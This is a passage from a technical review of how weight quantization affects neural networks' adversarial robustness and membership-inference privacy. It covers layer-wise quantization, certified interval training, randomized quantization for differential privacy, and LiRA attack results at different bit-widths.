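| CIFAR-10, feedback learning | 93.8% | 90.1% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost nearly all of its robustness because rounding sharply reduced its accuracy even on clean images. At 3 bits it classified only 19.8% of them correctly, so PGD had little accuracy left to remove.

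Song, Fallon and Li suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary to resist attacks but does not make it tolerate rounding. They used the largest singular value of the weight error ΔW to measure how much damage rounding could do in each layer. In the last layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, this value was above 2 for the adversarially trained network and lower for the other two. In the earlier layers, it was below 1 for all three.

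Their own remedy combines feedback learning with a nonlinear function, borrowed from telecommunications, that they apply to the weights of the last few layers after training:

F(w) = sign(w) · ln(1 + 255·|w|) / ln(256)

The resulting 3-bit network had 92.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 86.9% under white-box PGD, but only 23.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Song, Fallon and Li describe the function applied to the weights as a form of gradient masking. It turns a weight of 0.01 into 0.23 and a weight of 0.1 into 0.59. This probably makes the logits much larger and saturates the softmax, an obstacle that the Carlini-Wagner attack avoids. When they applied the function to a normally trained full-precision network, accuracy was 95.3% under BIM and 5.3% under Carlini-Wagner.

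### Choosing the grid layer by layer

In a follow-up study, *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021) kept most of the robustness after rounding the weights by letting each layer have its own bit-width and type of grid, either linear (evenly spaced) or logarithmic.

A logarithmic grid places more of its values near zero than a linear grid does, so it can better distinguish small weights. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 0.8. A linear 3-bit grid from −0.8 to 0.8 has the positive values 0.11, 0.34, 0.57 and 0.8, so weights of 0.1 and 0.2 both become 0.11. A logarithmic grid could have the positive values 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so the two weights would keep their different values.

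After adversarial training, the method treats each layer as follows:

1. Quantize the layer's weights to 1 bit on a linear grid.
2. Compute the largest singular value of the quantized weights, which limits how much the layer can enlarge an attacker's perturbation, and that of the rounding error ΔW.
3. Add bits until the first value is at most 10% above its full-precision level and the second is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.3 if the original weights have a largest singular value below 3, and 1.5 otherwise.
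4. Do the same with a logarithmic grid and keep whichever version has the smaller rounding error, by the same measure.

Song and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment. For their 32-layer CIFAR-10 network, the method selected logarithmic grids for every layer and assigned 4 bits to the first two layers and the last one, 2 bits to nine layers in between, and 3 bits to the other twenty. The average is about 2.8 bits per layer, slightly less than uniform 3-bit quantization.

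The table shows the results for adversarially trained networks. In the gray-box attack, the attacker knew the architecture but not the weights, and could make larger changes.

| Dataset and weights | Clean | White-box PGD | Gray-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full precision | 98.4% | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| MNIST, 3-bit linear | 42.7% | 40.2% | 42.4% |
| MNIST, 3-bit logarithmic | 93.5% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
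| MNIST, layer by layer | 94.3% | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 87.3% | 46.8% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit linear | 19.8% | 17.7% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit logarithmic | 33.9% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-10, layer by layer | 81.8% | 48.6% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, changing the quantization grid alone raised clean accuracy from 42.7% to 93.5% with the same number of bits. Adversarially trained weights can therefore tolerate 3 bits, and most of the earlier loss came from a poorly suited grid. On CIFAR-10, most of the recovery came from giving extra bits to a few layers. In the layers that the method treated differently, the average size of the rounding error hardly changed, but the error varied much less from layer to layer, which suggests that a few badly rounded layers had caused most of the harm.

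The layer-by-layer CIFAR-10 network was 1.8 points more accurate than the full-precision network under white-box PGD, but about 5 points less accurate under the gray-box attack and on clean images. The white-box gain is therefore weak evidence that quantization added any robustness.

### One network, several pipelines

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) argue that studies disagree because they combine training and quantization in different ways. They compared these pipelines on one network, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, quantizing weights and activations to the same bit-width. Their post-training quantization (PTQ) method uses finer steps where values are more common. They report accuracy on clean images and accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

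| Starting weights | Quantization method | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | PTQ | 77.1% / 46.4% | 77.0% / 46.6% | 76.2% / 47.8% |
| Adversarially trained | QAT on clean images | 90.9% / 0.0% | 90.5% / 0.0% | 89.0% / 0.1% |
| Adversarially trained | QAT on adversarial examples | 77.5% / 46.3% | 77.4% / 47.4% | 76.2% / 48.5% |
| Random | QAT on adversarial examples | 76.3% / 46.8% | 74.4% / 46.8% | 72.2% / 45.8% |
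| Normally trained | QAT on adversarial examples | 70.7% / 41.3% | 67.2% / 36.9% | 65.0% / 50.3% |

PTQ preserved the robustness of an adversarially trained network down to 4 bits. In Li and colleagues' figures, robustness in this pipeline rises slightly with fewer bits, from 46.4% to 47.8%, although they write that it falls. At 2 bits, PTQ failed and most of the training runs did not converge.

QAT on clean images destroyed the robustness completely. So did training on clean images at 32 bits, where there was no rounding, so the cause was the training data. The mistake is easy to make because people usually repair a quantized network by fine-tuning it on ordinary images, and the result looks like an improvement when measured by clean accuracy. At 4 bits, clean accuracy was almost 13 points higher than with PTQ.

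The highest figure in the table, 50.3%, is the least convincing. In that pipeline, accuracy under PGD was 37% at both 8 and 6 bits but jumped at 4 bits, even though clean accuracy fell. PGD lowered the 4-bit network's accuracy by only 15 points, compared with 26 to 31 points for every other adversarially trained network in the table. Li and colleagues tested these networks only against PGD, so gradient masking could explain the jump.

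They also tried a method that takes less computation, in which a quantized network is trained to imitate an adversarially trained full-precision one, without new adversarial examples. Starting from the robust network's weights, a 6-bit version reached 48.5% accuracy under PGD, and 47.9% when trained on 1% of the data. At 4 bits, accuracy depended heavily on the starting weights: it was 45.1% with robust weights, 34.6% with random ones and 19.4% with normally trained ones.

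Thorsteinsson and colleagues got a worse result from PTQ. They compressed a small network for clothing images and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 by either removing parts of them or quantizing them to 8 bits. Without fine-tuning, the compressed networks lost much of their clean accuracy and robustness. Fine-tuning on clean images restored the accuracy but reduced robustness, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples improved robustness in every case. In larger tests with two versions of AutoAttack's PGD, they report that adversarial fine-tuning brought the robustness of compressed networks close to that of networks with full adversarial training.

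A good 8-bit conversion normally reduces clean accuracy very little, so a large loss at 8 bits points to a problem with the conversion itself. *AERIAL* (2026) also suggests that careful 8-bit rounding has little effect on robustness, although its 8-bit decoders had no adversarial training. The accuracy of ShallowConvNet, the second EEG network in that study, was 42.4% under PGD before PTQ and 42.1% after.

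### Why studies disagree about bit-width

Many of the conflicting claims about bit-width concern networks that had almost no robustness before quantization. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models*, concluded that networks with fewer bits resist attacks better. They quantized ImageNet classifiers with QAT, without adversarial training, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack they tried, including AutoAttack.

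By this measure, a full-precision ResNet18 had 1.30% accuracy at the smallest of three perturbation sizes. The 8-bit versions had 1.36% to 1.50%, and the best 2-bit version had 5.55%, about four times the full-precision accuracy. At the two larger sizes, accuracy fell to 0%. Networks quantized with one of the three methods did well against FGSM and PGD but poorly against AutoAttack, so part of their apparent gain under the weaker attacks was probably not real.

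Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Without adversarial training, their quantized networks could not resist attacks at 8/255. At 1/255, rounding the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under PGD by 33.5 points, while rounding the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.3. This fits the idea that activation rounding absorbs very small perturbations. So does the ImageNet result in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, where the low-bit networks' advantage was at small ε.

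Lin and colleagues made the opposite claim, that quantization makes networks less robust, based on tests with FGSM at 8/255. Their networks also had no adversarial training, and at that bound even the full-precision one had almost no resistance to PGD. Using fewer bits can therefore help a normally trained network resist tiny perturbations but make it easier to fool with a single larger step. Either way, the network does not withstand a strong attack at the usual bound.

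Li and colleagues' pipeline explanation fits these results better than their classification of the earlier papers does. They list Xiao and colleagues among those who found that robustness falls with fewer bits, but Xiao and colleagues concluded the opposite. They cite Lin and colleagues for the view that robustness rises with fewer bits, although this was true only of some networks trained with Defensive Quantization.

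For adversarially trained networks, the bit-width matters less than the method. Li and colleagues' 4-bit and 8-bit networks stayed within about 2 points of full precision after post-training quantization, or after quantization-aware training that started from robust weights and used adversarial examples. Gupta and Ajanthan's networks lost 5 to 8 points with binary weights, even with adversarial training throughout. Song, Fallon and Li's networks lost far more than that with a uniform 3-bit grid, but a better grid recovered most of the loss.

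### Certified training

All these figures come from attacks, so they are only upper limits on robustness. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no allowed change can make the network misclassify a particular image. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train quantized networks so that such proofs are easy to find.

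Their method tracks a range of possible values for every neuron. Each input starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε. For a neuron with weights wⱼ and bias b, whose inputs have intervals with midpoints mⱼ and half-widths rⱼ, the sum has

midpoint m = Σ wⱼ · mⱼ + b

half-width r = Σ |wⱼ| · rⱼ

The network then multiplies the sum by a scale M and rounds down. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so it is enough to round the two ends of the interval:

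lower end = floor(M · (m − r)), upper end = floor(M · (m + r))

Suppose a neuron has inputs 10 and 6, weights 3 and −2, bias 1 and M = 1/4. If an attacker can change each input by 1, the sum has a midpoint of 19 and a half-width of 5, so it lies between 14 and 24. After scaling and rounding down, the output lies between 3 and 6. If the sum had been between 16 and 19, both ends would have rounded down to 4, which would prove that rounding removes the perturbation at this neuron.

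The last step in each layer clips the interval to the values the available bits can represent. If the lower end of the correct class's output interval is above the upper end of every other class's, no input change within the bound can alter the prediction. Training penalizes overlap between these intervals and uses the straight-through estimator for the rounding steps. The guarantee covers the quantized network itself, which matters because Giacobbe and colleagues showed that a proof for the full-precision version may not hold after quantization.

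Intervals can be too wide because they ignore how neurons' values depend on each other. If two neurons both output x, their difference is always 0, but when x can lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a difference between −2 and 2. Overlapping intervals therefore do not prove that an adversarial example exists. When intervals overlap, Lechner and colleagues search the region with PGD, and if the search fails, they split the region in two and check each half. A quantized input has finitely many possible values, so with enough time this process always either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

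The trained networks had 8-bit weights and activations, and the check on each MNIST and Fashion-MNIST image was limited to 20 seconds. For CIFAR-10, the table shows three settings of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified, change of up to 1 | Certified, change of up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
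| CIFAR-10, strongest weight decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, weakest | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

For changes of up to 4, the best earlier results Lechner and colleagues cite were 53% on MNIST and 36% on Fashion-MNIST, for smaller networks. Most of the improvement came from training. Splitting regions reduced the share of undecided Fashion-MNIST images only from 19.2% to 18.5%. The remaining undecided images may or may not be robust, so the network's true accuracy under attack lies between 59.8% and about 78%.

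On CIFAR-10, the developer must choose between a certified network that gets most clean images wrong and an accurate one with no certified robustness. Lechner and colleagues trace this partly to quantization. An 8-bit activation cannot exceed a fixed maximum, and the intervals often extend past it even when the ordinary activations do not. Suppose the maximum is 255 and a neuron normally outputs 40, but its interval runs from 0 to 600. The network clips the upper end to 255, and a small change in the weights leaves it there. The gradient at that end is zero, so training cannot narrow the interval. Lechner and colleagues suggest letting the quantization range adapt to the intervals during training.

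*Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses intervals to provide a related guarantee, that a network keeps a certain accuracy under a whole family of quantization methods. The guarantee covers rounding error but not adversarial changes to the input.

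## How lower precision could hide who was in the training data

A membership inference attacker looks for traces that training records left in a network's weights or outputs, which does not depend on altering inputs. Quantization might weaken these traces in three ways. Fewer bits per weight leave less room to store details of individual records. Rounding also changes the weights, which might hide each record's influence as random noise would. Finally, a network with coarse weights is less able to fit its training data closely, so its outputs on members and non-members of the training set should be more alike.

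### Counting bits

The experiments of Zhang and colleagues provide numbers for the storage argument. They trained ResNet18 networks on half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Such a network has about 11 million weights, and at 1.58 bits each, they hold about 17 million bits. Recording which images were in the training half takes about 50,000 bits, one per image, so the network could store the whole list almost 350 times.

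Storage starts to limit an attacker only when the network has fewer bits than there are candidate records. Suppose it had 5,000 bits for the 50,000 images. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that no attack could then be right about more than roughly 68% of the images on average. But those bits could still record exactly whether each of 5,000 images was in the training data, and nothing about the rest. An attacker who guessed the rest would be right only 55% of the time overall, though they would be certain about those 5,000.

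Even at 1.58 bits per weight, a network has enough space to store information that reveals membership. Counting bits cannot show that it does so, because training stores whatever lowers the loss, which need not reveal membership. If leakage falls at that precision, the reason must be which information rounding destroys.

### Rounding as noise

Differential privacy is the standard way to state how much protection noise provides. Youn, Ziani and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, give the usual definition. Let M be a randomized procedure, such as training a network, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's records. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

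Pr(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

A small ε and δ mean that adding or removing one person hardly changes the probability of any result. To apply this to membership inference, let E be the set of networks for which the attacker would say "member". The definition then gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, any possible attack that wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 0.27% of members.

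Ordinary rounding does not guarantee differential privacy because it is deterministic. Suppose training produces a weight of 0.149 with a certain record and 0.151 without it. On a grid with a step of 0.1, these round to 0.1 and 0.2. An attacker who knows the rest of the data and sees 0.2 can tell that the record was absent. The probability of getting 0.2 is 0 with the record and 1 without it, so no finite ε satisfies the definition of differential privacy unless δ is 1.

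A small shift carries only the weights nearest a rounding threshold across it, but a large network has many such weights. If one training record shifts every weight by 1% of a quantization step, and the weights lie at random relative to the thresholds, about 1% of the weights will cross one. In a network with 11 million weights, that is about 110,000 changed values.

The initial weights and the order of the images make training somewhat random. This randomness may hide whether some records were in the training data, but it has no known differential privacy bound ε, and deterministic rounding adds no randomness.

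Rounding at random between the two nearest levels is not enough either. On the same grid, 0.05 would become 0 or 0.1, and 0.15 would become 0.1 or 0.2, so a result of 0 rules out 0.15. Youn and colleagues point out that using a fixed pair of levels for each value breaks differential privacy.

Some mechanisms give a narrower guarantee. In *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (2025), the strongest privacy setting picks one of the two neighbouring levels at random, with equal probability. This hides where the value lay between them but still reveals its approximate size. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025), which uses a similar method on Wi-Fi signals, states that its guarantee applies only within each quantization cell.

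### Randomized quantization with a guarantee

The Randomized Quantization Mechanism of Youn and colleagues avoids this problem by also choosing the available levels at random. They designed it for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared network by sending gradients instead of their data. Each device limits every gradient entry x to the range from −c to c, and then does the following:

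1. Extend the range by Δ at both ends and place m evenly spaced levels between −(c + Δ) and c + Δ.
2. Keep the two outermost levels, and keep each of the others with probability q.
3. Find the closest kept levels below and above x, called lo and hi. Round x up to hi with probability (x − lo) / (hi − lo), and otherwise round it down to lo.

The average result is exactly x, so errors tend to cancel when the server combines many devices' gradients. For a small example, take c = 1, Δ = 0.5, m = 4 and q = 0.5. The levels are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the formula gives these probabilities:

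| Gradient entry | Result −1.5 | Result −0.5 | Result 0.5 | Result 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 64.6% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| 0 | 18.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 6.3% | 25.0% | 64.6% |

Every result is possible for every input. The largest ratio between two probabilities in the same column is 15.5, so ε is log(15.5), or about 2.7. Without the extension, an entry of exactly c would always produce the result c, and the guarantee would fail.

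An ε of 2.7 is weak protection, and it covers only one gradient entry in one message. Privacy losses add up over all entries and training steps, so protecting a whole network requires much more randomness per entry.

A randomized quantizer can also give more privacy at lower precision. The one in *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) works on values v between −A and A. At n bits, it averages 2^n − 1 independent draws, each of which is A with probability (A + v) / (2A) and −A otherwise. The average is correct in expectation, with a variance of

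(A² − v²) / (2^n − 1)

For A = 1 and v = 0, the variance is 1 at 1 bit, 0.067 at 4 bits and 0.004 at 8 bits. Fewer bits give more privacy because the receiver sees the result of fewer draws. Standard post-training quantization (PTQ) makes no random draws, so this relationship between precision and privacy does not apply to it.

### What PTQ can take away from an attacker

Post-training quantization (PTQ) can remove information about the training data, and under some conditions it cannot add any. If an attacker has the original weights w, and the developer's rounding method Q uses no training records, the attacker can compute Q(w) and run any attack that works on the quantized network. The best attack on the original network is therefore at least as strong as the best attack on the quantized one, at every false positive rate.

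A differentially private result keeps its guarantee under any further computation that does not go back to the private data. This is called the post-processing argument. *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Cut Release* (2026), for instance, treats the rounding of a released value as post-processing. So if the original network was differentially private, and quantizing it does not use the private data again, the quantized network is also differentially private, with the same ε and δ.

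The argument compares ideal attackers, so a particular attack could still do better on the quantized network if it makes poor use of the original weights. The argument also doesn't show how much information rounding removes, which could be almost none.

Quantization could add new information about the training images to a network if the developer calibrates the quantizer on them, because AdaRound uses the calibration images to choose how to round each weight. Zhang and colleagues calibrated on 1,024 training images, about 4% of the images each network had trained on. They chose training images to keep outside data from leaking into the network. Calibrating on public images would avoid both problems.

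With quantization-aware training (QAT), the argument implies only that the quantized network leaks no more than the full-precision copy of the weights kept during training. The developer would otherwise have released a normally trained full-precision network, and the argument doesn't compare the quantized network with that one.

Quantization could make membership inference easier for an attacker who sees only outputs, because this attacker cannot round the original weights themselves. Suppose a full-precision network reports a confidence of 1.00, to two decimals, for both a member and a non-member. If the quantized version reports 0.99 for the member and 0.90 for the non-member, the attacker can see a difference that was not visible in the original outputs.

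If the rounding used no training records, an attacker who has the original network learns nothing more from a quantized version, because the original weights already determine the quantized ones. But if AdaRound used training images to choose how to round, comparing the two versions shows which weights it did not round to the nearest value, and those choices depend on the images. Two quantized versions can also reveal more together than either does alone.

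### Fitting the training data less closely

Lower capacity might protect privacy by reducing overfitting. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) proves for a regression setting that attacks based on the loss can be almost perfect when training reaches a very small loss. It also shows that if a model depends on its data only through averages, leakage is at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of training records and a leakage of 1 means that a perfect attack exists. If the constant were 1, a model trained on 10,000 records would have a leakage of at most 0.01.

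Quantization-aware training (QAT) uses coarse weights during training, which can stop a network from fitting its training records closely. Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the weights after the network has fitted those records, so it can only disturb the fit. In both cases, a smaller gap between the network's outputs on members and non-members does not necessarily mean better privacy, because an attack's success also depends on how much the outputs vary from one network to another.

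In the earlier LiRA example, a record's converted confidence averaged 6 in networks trained on it and 3 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1. If quantization reduced the gap between the averages from 3 to 2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.67, the attack would work as well as before. If it left the gap at 3 but doubled the standard deviation, the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate would fall from about 46% to about 6%. Rounding can therefore act like noise against an attacker who has only the quantized network, though it provides no guarantee.

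Reduced overfitting may also protect some records much more than others. Aubinais and colleagues cite research showing that models are most likely to memorize unusual records. Coarser weights could make typical members look more like non-members while the network still memorizes the unusual ones. Coarser weights could also reduce accuracy, and a smaller full-precision network might provide the same privacy with the same loss of accuracy.

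### Membership inference security

The 2023 paper also defines a measure of privacy that does not depend on any particular attack. If members and non-members are equally common and both kinds of error count equally, membership inference security (MIS) is

MIS = 2 · (1 − accuracy of the best possible attack)

An MIS of 0 means some attack is always right, and an MIS of 1 means no attack beats guessing. If the best attack is right 75% of the time, the MIS is 0.5. The attacker sees the weights and may know the training procedure and the distribution of the data. MIS equals 1 minus the total variation distance between two situations, one where the attacker receives the weights with a training record and one where the record is new. This distance is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two.

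MIS describes a training procedure, not an individual network. It averages over records, so a high MIS in the balanced version does not show that every record is safe. The selective attack from the introduction to membership inference identified 5% of members with almost no false positives. If it labelled all the other records non-members instead of guessing, it would be right about 52.5% of the time, which on its own would correspond to an MIS of 0.95. The general definition of MIS can give more weight to true positives. Differential privacy covers every record and guarantees a minimum MIS, but a procedure can have an MIS close to 1 without being differentially private.

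### The theory for quantized networks

*An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models* (Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, 2026) studies how membership inference security (MIS) depends on the quantizer. Its theory lists every network that a quantizer can produce, ordered by expected loss on new data, so that entry 1 is the best. For 1-bit quantization of a network with d weights, the list has 2^d entries. The theory assumes that training picks the entry with the lowest average loss on the n training records. With enough data, this will nearly always be entry 1, whichever records the dataset contains, so the choice reveals almost nothing about them.

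How quickly this happens depends on how easily another entry can win by chance. For entry k, let δₖ be its expected loss minus that of entry 1, and let σₖ be the standard deviation of this difference across individual records. On n training records, the average difference has a mean of δₖ and a standard deviation of σₖ/√n. Entry k beats entry 1 if the average falls below 0, which has a probability of roughly e^(−n·δₖ²/(2σₖ²)). The entry most likely to do so sets the indicator:

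r = ½ · min over k > 1 of (δₖ² / σₖ²)

Under the theorem's assumptions, 1 − MIS shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−n·r). If the closest competitor has δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, then r = 0.00125, and e^(−n·r) is 0.29 for 1,000 records and about 0.000004 for 10,000. The first version of the study, *Membership Inference Risks in Quantized Models* (Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, February 2025), also proved that leakage falls exponentially as the dataset grows if the network and quantizer stay fixed.

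A rough calculation, not from either version, suggests why more bits should mean less security. Near the minimum of a smooth loss function, moving the weights a distance h raises the expected loss in proportion to h², while the loss on individual records changes in proportion to h. δ²/σ² is therefore proportional to h². One extra bit roughly halves the distance between neighbouring entries, which would cut r to a quarter, so the developer would need four times as many records for the same security.

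### Assumptions

The theorem lets both the network and the quantizer change as the dataset grows. It requires the loss gap between the two best entries to shrink towards zero, but more slowly than 1/√n. It also requires that only a limited number of entries matter in the limit, and that the differences between their losses vary enough from record to record. Two further conditions rule out extreme losses. A bounded loss satisfies one and makes the other easy to meet.

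The condition on the loss gap looks doubtful for large networks. With 25,000 records, 1/√n is about 0.006. If two binary networks differ in only one of 11 million weights, the gap between their expected losses will usually be much smaller than that, and the list contains a vast number of such pairs.

The proof also assumes that the quantizer chooses the network on the list with the lowest training loss. PTQ instead rounds a network trained in full precision, and the result may not be the one with the lowest loss. Finally, the theorem gives only an upper limit on leakage. A quantizer with a higher r has a lower limit, but it could still leak more than one with a lower r. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the indicator is useful for ranking quantizers.

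### Testing the indicator

Evaluating all 2^d networks is infeasible, so Aubinais and colleagues estimate r from the training run. After each epoch, they quantize the current weights and compute the loss on validation records. They use these quantized checkpoints in place of the full list, assuming that the networks with the lowest loss lie near the path that training takes.

The first test of the estimate used nine synthetic datasets. For each dataset, 300 single-layer networks were trained on 128 records each, and a classifier then learned to recognize members from the weights, the record and the loss. The ranking of quantizers by r had an average correlation of 0.86 with their ranking by the classifier's estimate of MIS. The ranking by r stabilized after about 15 training runs, compared with 150 for the classifier, which reduced the computation from about ten hours to one.

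The 4-bit and 5-bit quantizers were the least private. The most private was a 1.58-bit quantizer that zeroed the 90% of weights with the smallest magnitudes and kept only the signs of the rest. In the 2025 version, a 1.58-bit quantizer that zeroed 33% of the weights was more private than 1-bit sign quantization, although it stored more information per weight. Aubinais and colleagues concluded that the share of zeros seems to matter more than the number of bits, which is further evidence that storage alone doesn't explain privacy.

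The second test used language models fine-tuned on chemistry data and quantized to between 1 and 8 bits. Models with a higher r were harder to attack, including with offline LiRA, which used 35 reference models. For Llama3-8B, the correlation between r and the success of a loss attack with reference models was −0.87. This attack still identified about 32% of members on average across the quantizers, at a 10% false positive rate. Attacks without reference models mostly did little better than guessing, so they were of little use for comparing the quantizers.

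In the third experiment, small networks predicted properties of molecules, such as toxicity. Quantizing to 2 bits or more preserved accuracy but did not improve privacy as measured by r. The 1.58-bit quantizers improved privacy but lowered the networks' AUROC, a measure of how well they separate two classes, by about 10%. When networks had to predict a number instead of a class, those with fewer than 4 bits were almost always worse than predicting the average.

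Aubinais and colleagues found no quantizer that combined high security with strong performance. But their 1-bit and 1.58-bit methods in the synthetic and molecular tests were crude because they replaced weights with −1, 0 or 1 without a scale. Methods such as AdaRound preserve more accuracy at the same precision and could have a different trade-off between security and performance.

### Adversarial training can increase leakage

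Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that adversarial training, a defence against adversarial examples, can make membership inference easier. This training lowers the loss in a small region around each training image as well as on the image itself, so each image influences more of the network's behaviour. If the network resists attacks better around its training images than around new ones, an attacker can also test for membership by perturbing an image and measuring how the loss changes.

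Post-training quantization (PTQ) doesn't necessarily remove the additional leakage caused by adversarial training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network stayed robust after PTQ to 4 bits, so rounding to that precision preserved the behaviour that adversarial training had created around images. By the post-processing argument, careful PTQ won't make such a network leak more than its robust original to an ideal attacker who has the weights. But the quantized network could still leak more than a full-precision network that never had adversarial training.

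## Measured membership leakage at different bit-widths

Theory does not settle how much membership information quantized networks leak in practice, so researchers have measured it by attacking real networks. Under strong attacks, quantizing to 8 bits barely changes the leakage, and quantizing to 4 bits usually does not eliminate it. Earlier results were more encouraging, but they came from weak attacks.

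### Early results with threshold attacks

Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*, looked for networks that would run on wearables and other small devices without exposing their training data. Their attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if the network's highest class probability for it exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, making both weights and activations binary brought the attack's accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing.

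| Network | Test accuracy, full precision | Test accuracy, binary | Attack accuracy, full precision | Attack accuracy, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | 86.2% | 78.7% | 56.7% | 51.8% |
| AlexNet | 80.3% | 66.8% | 60.4% | 51.4% |
| VGG13 | 89.0% | 74.6% | 58.7% | 52.7% |

In exchange, the binary networks lost 7 to 14 points of test accuracy. They also fitted their training data much less closely. AlexNet's accuracy on its training images fell from 97.9% to 68.6%, which cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 17.5 points to 1.8.

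To recover lost accuracy, the Gecko method trains the binary network to imitate the predictions of a full-precision one, but this also brought back some of the leakage. A binary VGG13 trained to imitate its full-precision counterpart reached 81.6% test accuracy, and the attack's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 55.0%.

In the same experiments, SqueezeNet, a compact full-precision network that needs only 5 MB, had higher test accuracy (81.9%) and lower attack accuracy (53.1%) than the binary networks. The protection may therefore have come from the binary networks' low capacity, which a developer can also get by choosing a smaller network.

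In *Towards Model Quantization on the Resilience Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Kowalski, Famili and Lao ran the same kind of attack on ResNet-18 networks trained with quantized weights and activations. On CIFAR-10, they set the threshold to catch every member and measured attack precision, the share of flagged records that were members. It was 63% for the full-precision network, 56% with 16-bit weights and activations, and 54% with 4-bit ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the loss was between 0 and 3 points.

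Most of the drop on CIFAR-10 had therefore already happened at 16 bits. Rounding changes very little at that precision, so differences in training are a more likely cause. All the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, but the quantized ones had about 85% test accuracy and the full-precision one only 76%. The full-precision network overfitted more, which would make it easier to attack at any precision.

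A threshold that catches every member also flags many non-members. If the test used equal numbers of each, a precision of 63% means that the attack wrongly flagged 59% of the non-members, and a precision of 54% means that it flagged 85%. Neither figure measures how many members an attacker could identify with few mistakes.

A single threshold also misses the records that training affected most. Suppose a network gives an unusual training image a confidence of 0.80, but would have given it 0.05 without training on it. An attack with a threshold of 0.95 labels the image a non-member, and still does so if quantization lowers the confidence to 0.70. LiRA, which tests each image separately, would probably identify it as a member in both cases. Because the threshold attack misses such images even without quantization, it can't show whether quantization protects them.

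### Post-training quantization under LiRA

Zhang and colleagues ran LiRA with 64 shadow models, mostly against ResNet18 networks trained on half of the training images. They quantized only the weights, using three PTQ methods. One was AdaRound. BRECQ applies AdaRound to blocks of several layers at once, so that the layers can compensate for each other's errors. OBC rounds the weights one at a time, starting with those whose rounding does the least harm. (They describe quantizing the target network but not the shadow models, which may have weakened the attack at low precision.)

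On CIFAR-100, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 37.65% of members at full precision. With AdaRound, it identified 21.96% at 2 bits and 0.31% at 1.58 bits. The model's accuracy fell from 70.2% at full precision to 62.4% at 1.58 bits.

For a network trained on 25,000 images, the attack correctly identifies about 9,400 members at full precision and 78 at 1.58 bits. In each case, it also wrongly flags about 25 of 25,000 non-members. The reduction is large, but the 78 members are still exposed, because roughly three out of four images flagged at 1.58 bits are members.

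The reduction was smaller on CIFAR-10, where there was less leakage at full precision. LiRA identified 7.76% of members at full precision and 1.73% after OBC had quantized the network to 1.58 bits. At 4 bits, leakage was about the same as at full precision on all three datasets, though it was slightly higher on CIFAR-10 with AdaRound, at 7.90%.

On TinyImageNet, the third dataset, which has 200 classes of small photographs, LiRA identified 53.04% of members at full precision. At 2 bits, the online version of the attack still identified 13.11% of members with OBC and 9.83% with AdaRound. The offline version, which has no shadow models trained on the record being tested, identified almost none, so using it alone would wrongly suggest that 2-bit weights stop membership inference.

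The two versions probably differ because rounding adds noise to the network's confidence on every record. The online attack measures how much each record's confidence depends on membership, so noise hardly affects its score for records where membership makes little difference. The offline attack doesn't measure this, so noise can make the network's confidence on some non-members look unusually high, and the attacker then has to raise the threshold to keep false positives rare.

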